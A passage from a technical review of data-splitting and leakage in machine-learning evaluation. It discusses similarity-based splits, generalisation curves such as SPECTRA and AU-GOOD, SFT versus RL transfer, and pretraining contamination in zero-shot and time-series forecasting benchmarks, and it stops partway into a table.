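The neural network had a clear lead over the linear model on the random split but none under Refnd. It had apparently benefited more from close relatives of the test peptides in the training set. In one random test set, 1,494 peptides had a training neighbour that was at least 80% identical, while only 231 had none above 50%. MMseqs2 reduced the overlap, but a substantial fraction of its test peptides still had a training neighbour above the threshold. The final check in the list above is therefore worth doing even after using a clustering tool.

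No threshold suits every task. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the data that the model will meet in use and measuring how far each item is from its nearest training example. The designer then sets the threshold so that the distances between test and training data are similar to those measured for the sample. Some datasets can't be split at the desired threshold. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues wanted to keep RNA sequences from the same family together, which would have required a threshold below 0.6, but their dataset was too uniform to divide below 0.7. They acknowledge that some leakage may remain.

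A split can also rely on the wrong similarity measure. *Latent Retrieval Augmented Generation of Cross-Domain Protein Binders* (2025) points out that proteins with less than 40% sequence identity can still have similar three-dimensional shapes. If a model works with shapes, a split by sequence could therefore leave proteins in the training set that closely resemble the test proteins.

Clustering also works outside biology. In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) studied whether a classifier can learn an attribute such as "has four legs" from some objects and recognise it in very different ones. They used a dataset of 1,854 kinds of object, such as cats and chairs, and trained a simple classifier for each attribute on embeddings from image models. They compared five splits that were increasingly strict about keeping similar objects on the same side. The table shows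 the results for two image models. The score is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, minus the F1 that guessing would achieve.

| Split | SigLIP | Swin-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Similar pairs named by ChatGPT kept together | 43.7 | 42.0 |
| Objects with the closest embeddings kept together | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| Whole clusters of embeddings held out | 39.9 | 34.3 |
| Whole categories, such as containers, held out | 32.1 | 25.1 |

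ChatGPT's pairs covered only 12% of the objects, and grouping by closest embeddings left about 60% ungrouped, so many related objects could still fall on opposite sides of the split. The small losses in the second and third rows therefore don't show that the classifiers transfer well. Losses are much larger for clusters and categories, which both cover every object.

### Letting a model's embeddings choose the test set

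Clustering on embeddings can go a step further and search for the region where a model is likely to fail. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, did this with two sets of social media posts that people had labelled for hate speech. They first trained a language model on the labels, extracted its embedding for each post, and clustered the embeddings. They then chose about 10% of the posts for the test in one of two ways:

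- **Subset-Sum-Split** looks for clusters that together have the right number of posts from each class. These clusters can lie far apart.
- **Closest-Split** starts with the cluster that is farthest from all the others and adds its nearest neighbours, so that the test set is a single region missing from training.

Both methods keep class proportions the same in the training and test sets. On Reddit posts, the four language models tested reached an F1 score of about 82% for hate speech under a random split, but mostly scored between 0 and 25% under Closest-Split. On the other dataset, HateXplain, scores fell by about 36 points, to chance level or below.

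These results are hard to interpret as transfer to a new kind of post. Züfle and colleagues looked for a simple property that would explain why the test posts were difficult, such as unusual words or unfamiliar targets of hatred, and found none that held in both datasets. In one of the splits they plotted, the test posts lay between the regions for hateful and normal posts, with the classes mixed together. The procedure may have selected borderline posts, some of which would be hard to classify even with similar ones in training. The researchers warn that their splits probably underestimate real-world performance. Such splits are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for predicting how often a system will fail in use.

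### Splitting by date or by combination

For a split by date, the designer chooses a cut-off date, trains on everything before it and tests on everything after. This resembles how people use predictors, on data that arrive after training, but the later data may not differ from the earlier data.

Spinner and colleagues used four experiments from 2012 to 2015 on the bacterial enzyme β-lactamase. They trained on the 2012 data and tested on the three later experiments, then moved the cut-off forward a year at a time. Training on 2012 alone gave a correlation of about 0.6, and each added experiment improved the score. But the four experiments measured almost the same mutants, so the training data already included an earlier measurement of nearly every test mutant. This split tests whether results carry over to a new experiment, but not whether the model can predict new mutants. The scores for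 different cut-offs also come from different test sets, since each experiment added to training leaves one fewer to test on. Testing every version on the 2015 experiment alone would better measure the value of more data.

A split by combination holds out pairs like the "new pair" cells in the grid of drugs and proteins. The designer needs to check that both parts of each test pair still appear in training, because otherwise some pairs will test a new part instead of a new combination.

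Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, study constructions, which are sentence patterns with a meaning of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", the pattern conveys that the hammering made the metal flat. If a verb appears in the test set for one construction, they keep it out of the training data for that construction, though it can still appear in the training data for others. A model therefore can't succeed just by remembering what a verb meant in that pattern.

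Success with new verbs still doesn't prove that a model has learned the pattern. After training on these data, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 57% to 66% on a separate set of hand-written sentences with the same constructions. On sentences where a different construction has the same word order, it improved only from 33% (chance) to 39%.

### Holding out the validation set too

If developers hold out whole variants for the test set but pick validation examples at random from the rest, they will choose the settings and stopping point that work best on familiar variants. They can avoid this by applying the same splitting rule twice, first to separate the test set and then to separate the validation set from what remains, as Lavertu and colleagues did.

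Suppose a laboratory has knockdown data from ten cell lines:

1. It sets aside two lines for the test.
2. It sets aside two of the other eight for validation, making sure that they have no close relatives among the remaining six.
3. It trains candidate models on the six, and uses the two validation lines to choose the settings and the stopping point.
4. It scores the chosen model once on the two test lines.

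Two validation lines may be unusual, so it is more reliable to hold out each of the eight lines in turn and average the results. This takes more computing, since comparing 20 settings would require 8 × 20 = 160 training runs, or 800 if the laboratory also rotates through five pairs of test lines.

Ferrer Florensa and colleagues measured the effect of omitting this precaution. They used DeepLoc, a neural network that predicts where in a cell a protein is found, and data on 19,171 proteins. They set aside a test set of proteins with no close relatives in the remaining data, then divided that data either at random or with SpanSeq. They trained the network four times for each kind of split, with 800 passes through the data each time, and kept the version with the best validation score.

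With SpanSeq, the validation score peaked after 105 to 165 passes and then declined as the network began to fit quirks of the training data. With random validation sets, there was no such decline, and the best versions came after 193 to 780 passes, which wasted training time. The random validation scores were also higher than the same models' scores on the separate test set, so they made the models look better than they were. The versions chosen with random validation did slightly worse on that test set, but the researchers consider the difference too small to show that random validation harmed the final model.

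The hate speech experiment is a starker example. In most cases, models trained for Closest-Split had validation accuracies about 5 points higher than models trained on random splits. Developers who watched only those scores would have had no warning of the collapse on the test set.

The rule for making the validation set needs to be explicit. Mackintosh and colleagues keep test verbs out of both the training and validation sets, but their rule allows validation verbs to appear in training. Choices based on that validation set could therefore favour models that memorise verbs seen in training. Taking labelled validation examples from the target variants doesn't solve this, because those examples count towards the budget k.

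### Side effects of hard splits

A model may score lower on a hard split because the split changed the training data in other ways, rather than because the model failed to transfer.

**A smaller training set** could explain a lower score. In the mutant example, the random and position-based splits both leave 1,520 mutants for training, so size can't explain the difference between them. Similarity-based splits often discard more data. Refnd deleted about a fifth of the 11,059 peptides because they were linked to others, leaving about 8,870 on average across training, validation and test. Lavertu and colleagues therefore cut the training sets for the random and MMseqs2 splits to the same size as Refnd's. Otherwise, some of the fall in the neural network's score from 0.664 to 0.505 could have come from the smaller training set.

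A hard split can also leave out training data that the model needs to learn the task at all. Züfle and colleagues checked for this by setting aside 10% of the posts at random before making any split. The models trained for Closest-Split did about as well on these posts as models trained on randomly chosen data. The training data were therefore good enough for ordinary posts, and the failure was specific to the held-out region.

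**A change in label balance** can make scores hard to compare. In *SaltyMeta*, 49% of the training peptides and 45% of the test peptides are salty, a difference small enough to have little effect. The problem is worse when the held-out categories are large. In the study by Fircă and colleagues, most objects with four legs are mammals, so holding out the mammals would remove most of the positive examples of that attribute from training. The researchers tried to keep the share of positive examples similar in the training and test sets, and for some attributes they let the test set grow from 20% to as much as half of the data. They still had to drop 66 of the 277 attributes. Their results therefore apply only to attributes that are spread over several categories, and some of the drop in scores on the hardest split may come from smaller training sets.

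Exact balance isn't always desirable, however. If hate speech is rarer on a new platform than on the old ones, a deployed system will have to cope with that difference. A designer can report one score with balanced labels, to isolate the effect of new content, and another with the natural proportions.

A split tuned against one model may be unfair to that model and easy for others. Testing the split on models that weren't used to make it can reveal this. In the hate speech study, splits made with one language model were also hard for the other three, though usually a little less so. All four models have a similar design, so this doesn't show that the splits would be hard for a very different kind of model.

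Fircă and colleagues made their clusters with embeddings from Swin-V2, which could bias the cluster split against that model. Swin-V2 scored 8.9 points lower on the cluster split than on the random split, while the other three image models lost only 5.0 to 5.7 points. But it also lost the most when the researchers held out whole human-defined categories, 18.1 points against 10.4 to 12.9. Swin-V2 may simply transfer less well, so its larger drop on the cluster split isn't enough to show that the clusters were biased against it.

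A new split also makes results hard to compare with earlier work. For two established drug-binding datasets, *Monkey King Bang* kept the official splits and removed any official test pairs from an additional dataset. This preserves the comparison and prevents direct leakage, but it can't make the official splits stricter.

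## Measuring how far the test variants lie from training

A score on held-out data is hard to interpret unless readers know how much those data differ from the training set. Suppose one model scores 0.75 on a set of unseen proteins and another scores 0.65 on a different set. The first model may generalise better, or its test proteins may have closer relatives in training. Researchers often call such tests "out-of-distribution", but Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, point out that the term has no precise definition for molecules and studies rarely measure how similar the training and test sets are.

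Knowing the type of split isn't enough to tell how far the test variants lie from training. Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, tested models that predict the activity of PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a particular protein. With a random split, a simple model reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking an active molecule above an inactive one) of 0.902. A scaffold split should be harder, because it puts all molecules with the same core structure in either training or test, but the score was 0.897. Almost all the test molecules in the scaffold split (99.6%) had a target protein that also appeared in training.

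A better approach is to state a transfer distance, which measures how different the test data are from the training data, and to test the model at several distances. The scores can then be plotted as in a learning curve, but with distance on the horizontal axis instead of the budget k.

Such a curve can separate models that look equal on a single test. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, compared models that forecast hospital patients' laboratory results. Two versions of one model had similar errors under a random split of patients, but the one using the researchers' own method stayed more accurate as the test patients became less like the training patients. For molecules, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) warns that good results on familiar data don't guarantee good results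 in every out-of-distribution setting.

### How SPECTRA builds the curve

Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, introduced SPECTRA, a procedure that makes many splits of one dataset with less and less similarity between training and test:

1. **Define similarity.** For a collection of different proteins, two sequences count as similar if they match at more than 30% of their aligned positions. For mutated versions of the same gene, they count as similar if they share at least one mutation.
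2. **Link the similar pairs** to form a graph.
3. **Thin the graph.** Put the examples in random order, keep the first one, and delete each of its neighbours with probability p. Then do the same for the next surviving example, and so on.
4. **Split the survivors** at random, with 80% for training and 20% for the test.
5. **Compute the cross-split overlap**, which is the share of test examples that have at least one similar example in training.
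6. **Train the model again** on the new training set and score it on the new test set.

Ektefaie and colleagues call p the spectral parameter. At p = 0 the procedure deletes nothing, so the result is an ordinary random split. At p = 1 it deletes every neighbour, so no two survivors are similar and the overlap is zero. The researchers raise p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and make three splits at each value, for a total of 63. They then plot the score s against p and take the area under the curve:

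AUSPC = ∫₀¹ s(p) dp

Because p runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average height of the curve.

This retraining can be slow. According to the preprint of *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, computing a full curve took an hour for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and five days for a fine-tuned protein language model.

The method showed that existing benchmarks cover little of the curve. In one benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise a protein's fold from its sequence, two standard splits had overlaps of 97% and 71%. The accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower on the second split than on the first.

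Ektefaie and colleagues trained models to predict from the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria whether an infection resists the antibiotic rifampicin. Logistic regression scored above 0.9 at p = 0 but about 0.5, no better than guessing, at p = 1. Three neural networks still scored above 0.7 at p = 1. A few very common mutations cause most resistance, and many rare ones cause the rest. Good results on the common mutations had supported the development of commercial tests, but researchers later found that these tests misclassified many infections in regions where other mutations are more common.

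Logistic regression still had an area of 0.86. A high average can therefore hide a complete failure at the far end of the curve, so anyone who uses the area to compare models should also look at the curve.

Areas are also hard to compare between datasets because the same p can produce different overlaps. At p = 0.475, the overlap was 71% in the fold benchmark but 52% in a benchmark on local protein structure.

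Another drawback of SPECTRA is that it discards data. Suppose a dataset contains 11,000 sequences in 1,000 groups of 11, and sequences are similar only within their group. At p = 0, the training set has 8,800 sequences. At p = 1, only one sequence from each group is kept, which leaves 800 for training. Some of the fall in score could come from the smaller training set. Reimer and colleagues also found that scores varied more at low overlap, probably in part because so few molecules were left. Cutting all training sets to the same size, as Lavertu and colleagues did, would work here too, but it would lower the scores at high overlap.

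### The PROTAC curve and the range it covers

Klamt and colleagues made a similar curve for their 10,748 PROTAC measurements. They described each molecule by the chemical fragments it contains, and measured the similarity of two molecules with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. They then limited how similar any test molecule could be to any training molecule.

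| Similarity ceiling | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.826 | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.652 |
| Standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.039 |

The score falls by 0.246 in total. Lowering the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.90 removes the closest relatives and reduces the score by only 0.011, while lowering it from 0.60 to 0.50 reduces the score by 0.092. This last figure is the least certain because the results vary more at low ceilings.

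The curve stops at 0.50 because there were too few test molecules to extend it further. Almost none had a nearest training neighbour below 0.4, and the few that did were often all active or all inactive, which leaves AUROC undefined.

Klamt and colleagues report a normalised area of 0.790 over this range, and warn against comparing it with areas over the full range from 0 to 1. The table shows that the same model would have had an area of 0.840 if the curve had stopped at a ceiling of 0.70. A dataset with few unusual molecules can therefore make a model look better because the model can't be tested at large distances. The horizontal axis also differs from SPECTRA's. SPECTRA keeps one definition of "similar" and changes how many test examples have a similar example in training, while this sweep changes the definition and allows no overlap.

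The researchers also held out each target protein in turn, which gave an AUROC of 0.668. This is slightly above the 0.652 at the end of the curve, although they describe it as lower than every point on it. The two figures are hard to compare because the 0.668 is an average of separate scores for each protein, whereas the curve appears to pool all the molecules. Pooling lets a model score higher by learning which proteins are generally easy to destroy. On the random split, the pooled score was 0.902 and the average over proteins was 0.755.

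### Weighting the curve by intended use

The plain area gives every distance the same weight, although a laboratory may care about only some of them. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, proposed a weighted version called AU-GOOD. The user takes the cases on which they plan to use the model, finds the similarity of each one to its nearest training example, and sorts them into bands:

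AU-GOOD = Σ wⱼ · sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the model's score at similarity threshold j, and wⱼ is the share of intended cases in the corresponding band. Suppose half of a company's new PROTACs have a nearest neighbour at a similarity of about 0.90 and half at about 0.80. The curve above then gives an estimate of (0.887 + 0.826) / 2 ≈ 0.86. For a more unusual collection, split evenly between 0.60 and 0.50, the estimate is about 0.70. These estimates are rough because the AUROC of a mixed collection isn't exactly the average of the AUROCs of its parts.

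A model that does well close to the training data can be the best choice for the first collection and a poor one for the second. The user can find this out without retraining any model, because only the weights change. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues also keep every example in the dataset when they split it, which avoids the shrinking training sets of SPECTRA, but they acknowledge that they have not checked their estimates against new experiments.

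### The Generalization Spectrum

The curves so far were made by sorting the examples in an existing dataset by distance. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, instead created test problems at chosen distances from each training problem. They matched each of 64 competition programming problems, called seeds, with problems that share less and less with it.

| Level | What differs from the seed | Similarity of the text to the seed | Average difficulty rating |
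|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing | – | 1706 |
| D1 | The program must be in C++ instead of Python | 1.00 | 1706 |
| D2 | A new story surrounds the same task | 0.51 | 1736 |
| D3 | The problem is different but belongs to the same family of algorithms | 0.37 | 1905 |
| D4 | The problem has no deliberate connection to the seed | 0.35 | 2076 |

In one seed problem, for instance, the task is to determine whether a girl can cross a two-row maze while some cells turn to lava and back. In the D2 problem, a maintenance trolley has to reach its depot along two parallel railway lines while sections close and reopen, and the same program solves both problems. The D3 problem, about bus routes between cities, also involves finding paths but needs a different solution.

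GPT-5.2 wrote the D2 stories. Gemini-3-Pro checked that each new problem was equivalent to the original and solved it from scratch. Its program had to pass the original tests.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model, on the seeds. Let rᵢ be the share of attempts that solve a problem at level i before this training, and rᵢ′ the share afterwards. The gain is rᵢ′ − rᵢ. Since a model that already solves 80% of problems can't gain more than 20 points, Zhang and colleagues also divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

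normalised gain nᵢ = (rᵢ′ − rᵢ) / (1 − rᵢ)

If a model goes from 0.24 to 0.62, for example, its gain is 0.38 and its normalised gain is 0.38 / 0.76 = 50%. To measure how far the gains are concentrated near the seeds, the researchers compare the two closer levels with the two more distant ones:

near-far gap = (n₁ + n₂) / 2 − (n₃ + n₄) / 2

### Comparing methods at matched recall

Zhang and colleagues used these measures to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a reference solution and the reasoning behind it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and receives a reward when one passes all the tests.

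A method may do better on other problems simply because it has learned the seeds more thoroughly. The researchers therefore saved many versions of the model during training and compared versions at matched recall, meaning that they solved about the same share of the seeds. The table shows the results when both methods solved about 70% of the seeds.

| Level | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Gain | Reinforcement learning | Gain |
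|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0, same problem | 0.26 | 0.69 | +0.43 | 0.71 | +0.46 |
| D1, new language | 0.24 | 0.44 | +0.20 | 0.63 | +0.38 |
| D2, new story | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.43 | +0.14 |
| D3, same family | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| D4, no connection | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.34 | +0.12 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped when only the programming language changed, but not when the same task had a new story. On other problems from the same family, the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning produced gains at every level. A loss of 0.06 is only about four problems out of 64, so the small differences need caution. The researchers calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ by 0.01 from the gains implied by the scores shown.

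The errors suggest that the fine-tuned model had partly learned to recognise the original problems by their wording. On those problems, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the model choose an unsuitable algorithm much less often. When the problems were given a new story, the model made this error 125 times after reinforcement learning but 172 times after fine-tuning, close to the untrained model's 177.

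The near-far gap can't show on its own which method is better, because it measures only how much the gains shrink between near and far variants. In this comparison, the gap is 21.9 percentage points for reinforcement learning and 18.4 for supervised fine-tuning, so the gains from reinforcement learning are more concentrated near the seeds, even though they are larger at all four transfer levels.

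The two models also had different amounts of training when their recall matched. The fine-tuned model took 1,900 steps to reach this level, and the other took 220. The extra training could have damaged the fine-tuned model's general ability, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its score on D3 had already fallen to 0.19 after 100 steps.

Equal recall may also have different causes, because a model can solve a seed either by remembering the solution or by having become a better programmer. Reinforcement learning never gives the model the reference solution, and it improved results even on unconnected problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning turns memorisation into transfer more efficiently, but the model may instead have memorised less and learned more general skills.

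In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on correct solutions it had written itself. At the same recall, it scored 0.31 on D3 and 0.33 on D4, almost the same as with reinforcement learning. The losses on distant problems therefore seem to come from imitating someone else's solutions, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. Reinforcement learning still scored clearly higher on D1 and D2.

The researchers also gave the untrained model one solved seed in its prompt as a worked example. When the seed matched the test problem, the model gained 0.33 on D1 and 0.35 on D2, where the task was the same but in a new form. It lost 0.07 on D3 and 0.12 on D4, where the task was different.

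In a repeat with 256 seeds, reinforcement learning again did best on D1 and, by a smaller margin, on D2, but the methods gave similar results on D3 and D4. The evidence for reinforcement learning's advantage is therefore stronger close to the seeds than further away.

### Distance depends on the similarity measure

A distance scale is useful only if it captures the differences that affect the model's performance. Reimer and colleagues, for example, measured cross-split overlap as the average similarity over all pairs of one training and one test molecule. Suppose a test molecule is identical to one of 1,000 training molecules and has nothing in common with the other 999. Its average similarity is 0.001, which makes it look very distant, although a model could copy the answer from the identical training molecule. Ektefaie and colleagues' definition counts the same molecule as overlapping.

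This affects how to read the main result of Reimer and colleagues, that common "hard" splits are often close to random. They compared random splits with scaffold splits and with UMAP splits, which arrange the molecules on a two-dimensional map, group them by position and hold out one group. In three of eight datasets, the average similarity between training and test molecules did not differ significantly across the three types of split. One of these datasets records which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The AUROC of Chemprop, a neural network, fell on this dataset from 0.92 under random splits to 0.77 under UMAP splits. The UMAP splits were therefore clearly harder for this model, although the average similarity did not show it.

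It is safer to choose the measure before seeing the scores of the models under comparison, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a second measure. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues recommend using scores in the choice. They first select the measures that allow the widest range of thresholds, then choose the one for which similarity and score are most closely related. The best choice differed between their six datasets. But a model that generalised perfectly would score equally well at every distance from training, and under this rule that would count against the measure. Reimer and colleagues describe the same circularity in judging splits by model performance, since any split on which a model does well then counts as easy.

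If performance varies widely between splits at the same distance, the distance measure may be leaving out something that affects performance. In the rifampicin data, one network's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.1 between splits with nearly the same p. Most resistance mutations lie in one short region of a gene, and Ektefaie and colleagues found that the network did worse when the training and test mutations covered different parts of that region. A protein language model that takes in a much longer stretch of sequence did not have this problem.

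The missing factor may be differences in how laboratories measure, rather than a property of the molecules. For 36 proteins with PROTAC data from several publications, Klamt and colleagues held out one publication at a time. The AUROC fell from 0.802 under a random split to 0.678, although the training data still included the same protein. Holding out the whole protein lowered it only slightly further, to 0.653. The researchers attribute most of the loss to measurement differences between laboratories, and they found that results for the same compound typically differed by a factor of 3.7 between publications. But each publication probably also covers its own series of related molecules, so some of the loss may come from chemical distance.

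### Difficulty can change along with distance

Test problems further from the training data may also be harder in themselves. In the Generalization Spectrum, the average difficulty rating rises from 1706 for the seeds to 2076 for D4. A lower score on D4 could therefore reflect harder problems as well as weaker transfer.

The rise matters less for the main model than the ratings suggest. Zhang and colleagues selected problems that this model sometimes solved but usually failed, and before training it scored between 0.22 and 0.29 at every level. Measuring gains from these starting points removes most of the remaining difference. The problems may still differ in how easy they are to improve on, since a higher-rated problem may need skills that practice on the seeds wouldn't provide.

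The same levels varied much more in difficulty for a second model, based on Llama. Before training, it solved 18% of the original problems, 16% of those with a new story and 12% of those from the same family, but only 2% when it had to write the original programs in C++. This C++ level, D1, is the closest to the original problems, yet it was the hardest for this model. Without the scores from before training, a reader could have mistaken the model's weak C++ for a failure to transfer what it had learned.

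## Checking that a pretrained model has not already seen the test

A team's split controls only its own data, so a pretrained model may already have been trained on the target variants. Suppose a laboratory holds out every knockdown in one cell line, then fine-tunes a model already trained on published knockdowns from the same line. The test isn't zero-shot, even though the laboratory split its own data correctly.

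Pretraining data can leak a test directly, by containing the test data, or indirectly, by containing closely related data, such as readings from another sensor that recorded the same storm. A designer can find similar examples within one benchmark by comparing its files, but pretraining corpora can be enormous, and many developers don't disclose them.

A model can also benefit from a benchmark without seeing any test questions. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave language models extra training on benchmark data. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 correctly answered 72% of the yes/no questions in the BoolQ benchmark. It answered 89% correctly after training on the training sets of BoolQ and other benchmarks, and 99% after training on the test questions as well. The 89% is a fair score on new questions,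 but it isn't a zero-shot score, because the model had trained on labelled examples of the same task. Zhou and colleagues added the benchmark data in concentrated form at the end of training, so accidental leakage would probably have a smaller effect.

### "Unseen" classes in ImageNet

Computer vision researchers met this problem early, in zero-shot benchmarks that test whether a method can recognise new classes from lists of attributes. Many methods represented each photograph by the output of a neural network pretrained to recognise the 1,000 classes in a standard part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

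In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), Xian, Schiele and Akata pointed out that some of the "unseen" test classes were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to pretrain the network. The overlap covered 6 of the 10 test classes in AWA1 (animals), 7 of 12 in aPY (animals and objects), 6 of 72 in SUN (scenes) and 1 of 50 in CUB (birds). ImageNet has about 1,000 labelled images of each of these classes, so the network had already trained on about 1,000 images of leopards before a test that was supposed to allow no labelled training images of them.

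The researchers made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of which are among the 1,000. An extended version of *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) compares 13 methods on the old and new splits. The table gives the accuracy of four of these methods, in per cent.

| Method | AWA1, old split | AWA1, new split | CUB, old split | CUB, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
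| GFZSL | 80.5 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 53.9 |

On AWA1, all 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 percentage points, and SAE fell from first place to ninth. On CUB, where the old split had only one overlapping class, no method's score changed by more than 4 points.

The new splits also changed the test classes, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from how hard those classes are. On aPY, nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the new split, even though more than half of the old test classes had been in ImageNet. The old splits themselves give better evidence of leakage, since every method was more accurate on the test classes that were in ImageNet than on the others.

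Some researchers soon adopted the new splits. Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, reported 85.8% accuracy on the old animal split but called this and their other old-split results "inconclusive" as evidence of zero-shot learning. Comparing class names can miss some overlaps, so for video, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) removed test classes that resembled a pretraining class in appearance or meaning. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Zero-Shot Learning* page, the image splits later needed a correction, which made no significant difference to the results.

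### The audit of forecasting models

Forecasting researchers now face the same problem with many more datasets. A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use. Developers pretrain foundation models such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai on series from many fields so that the models can forecast a new series without further training. Benchmark designers often take test series from the same public archives as the pretraining data.

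In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Lag-Llama was pretrained on one of the datasets, Australian Electricity Demand, while Chronos was tested on it zero-shot.

Dataset names do not reliably reveal such overlaps. "Elecdemand" is part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000, and another electricity dataset appears under three names. Two archives each have a car-ride dataset with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

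Meyer and colleagues also looked for signs that leakage had affected published results. One comparison of forecasting models had accidentally included three test datasets used to pretrain TimesFM and two other models. On these datasets, Meyer and colleagues report that models that had trained on them had errors "47% - 184% lower" than the best models that hadn't. On the other datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

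An error can't be 184% lower, so the figures may mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. In that case, the errors on the leaked datasets were about 32% to 65% lower, which is still a far larger lead than elsewhere. But this evidence comes from only three datasets, and the models may have done well on them partly for other reasons.

A comparison between two versions of Moirai comes closer to an experiment. Aksu and colleagues, who created the GIFT-Eval benchmark, retrained Moirai on a corpus that did not overlap with their test data and compared it with the original, which had been trained on some of that data. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. The gap was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one. These figures are approximate, because the two corpora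 also differed in other ways and the published table repeats six pairs of values under two datasets, probably by mistake.

### Leakage through related series

Leaving the test series out of the pretraining data isn't enough if related series cover the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast Madrid metro journeys in 2024 without training on any metro data. The average error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% less, when it continued through that period. A real forecaster couldn't get this advantage, because bus, train and road data for the forecast period wouldn't exist yet.

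The Madrid series were nearly all closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tried a more mixed training set. They trained two versions of a small model on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices from outside the S&P 500, and used them to forecast the S&P 500 during the Covid crash of 2020. The seven indices ended in December 2019 in the first version's training data and continued through 2020 in the second's. The second version's average error up to the start of May was 12% lower, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two versions had almost the same average error. This suggests that the second version had learned the shape of the crash from the other indices.

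### What the rain gauges showed

These experiments measured leakage by comparing training corpora. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) instead measured it in released models, using daily US rainfall records. The published training files for Chronos include one group of rain gauges but not others in the same national network.

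The researchers took 300 windows from gauges in the training files, each covering 576 days between 2010 and 2014. The model receives the first 512 days and forecasts the other 64. After converting the units, the researchers matched 299 windows with the training files value by value. They excluded the remaining window because it was missing a day.

For comparison, they took 300 windows from the same years at gauges outside the training files. These gauges were typically 39 km from the nearest gauge in the files, close enough to record many of the same storms. If training on a gauge's own record helped, Chronos should forecast the first group better.

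Yang and colleagues measured the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives the true values a higher probability. Two common error measures were almost useless because about 73% of days were dry, so the models' central forecast was usually zero. One of these measures gave a Chronos model the same average score as always forecasting no rain.

For the Chronos model with 46 million parameters, the average loss was 139.7 on gauges in the training files and 134.7 on their neighbours. The gauges that the model had trained on were therefore slightly harder to forecast. This could have hidden an advantage from training, so the researchers calculated a difficulty score for each window without using any model:

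d = average daily rain in the 64 forecast days / average day-to-day change in the previous 512 days

They then fitted this equation to all the windows:

loss = α + β · (1 if the gauge is in the training files, otherwise 0) + γ · d + error

A negative β would mean that, at equal difficulty, Chronos did better on gauges from its training files. The estimate was +3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The lower end of the interval is the largest advantage from leakage that it allows, and equals 4.8% of the neighbours' average loss. Across four sizes of Chronos, this bound ranged from 4.8% to 5.2%. Allowing for nearby gauges recording the same storms raised it to at most 5.7%.

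The adjustment assumes that the two groups differ in no other important way. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran five models from three other families whose published training data don't list these gauges. Those models also did worse on the gauges from the Chronos files, by a similar amount, so the extra loss seems to come from the gauges and not from training. Comparing Chronos with these models gave a bound of 5.8% without using the difficulty score.

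Leakage may still have had an effect. The study would have reliably detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the bound is tighter than that partly because the measured difference went in the opposite direction. The bound also covers only the benefit from a gauge's own record, since both groups could benefit from nearby gauges and from what Chronos had learned about American weather in general.

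### How many copies it takes

Yang and colleagues also added rainfall windows to a new training set, continued training several models on it, and counted how many times each model was trained on a window. They called this count, or dose, detectable if the model improved clearly more on the added windows than on 400 windows it was never trained on.

| Model | Exposures before exact copies were detectable |
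|---|---|
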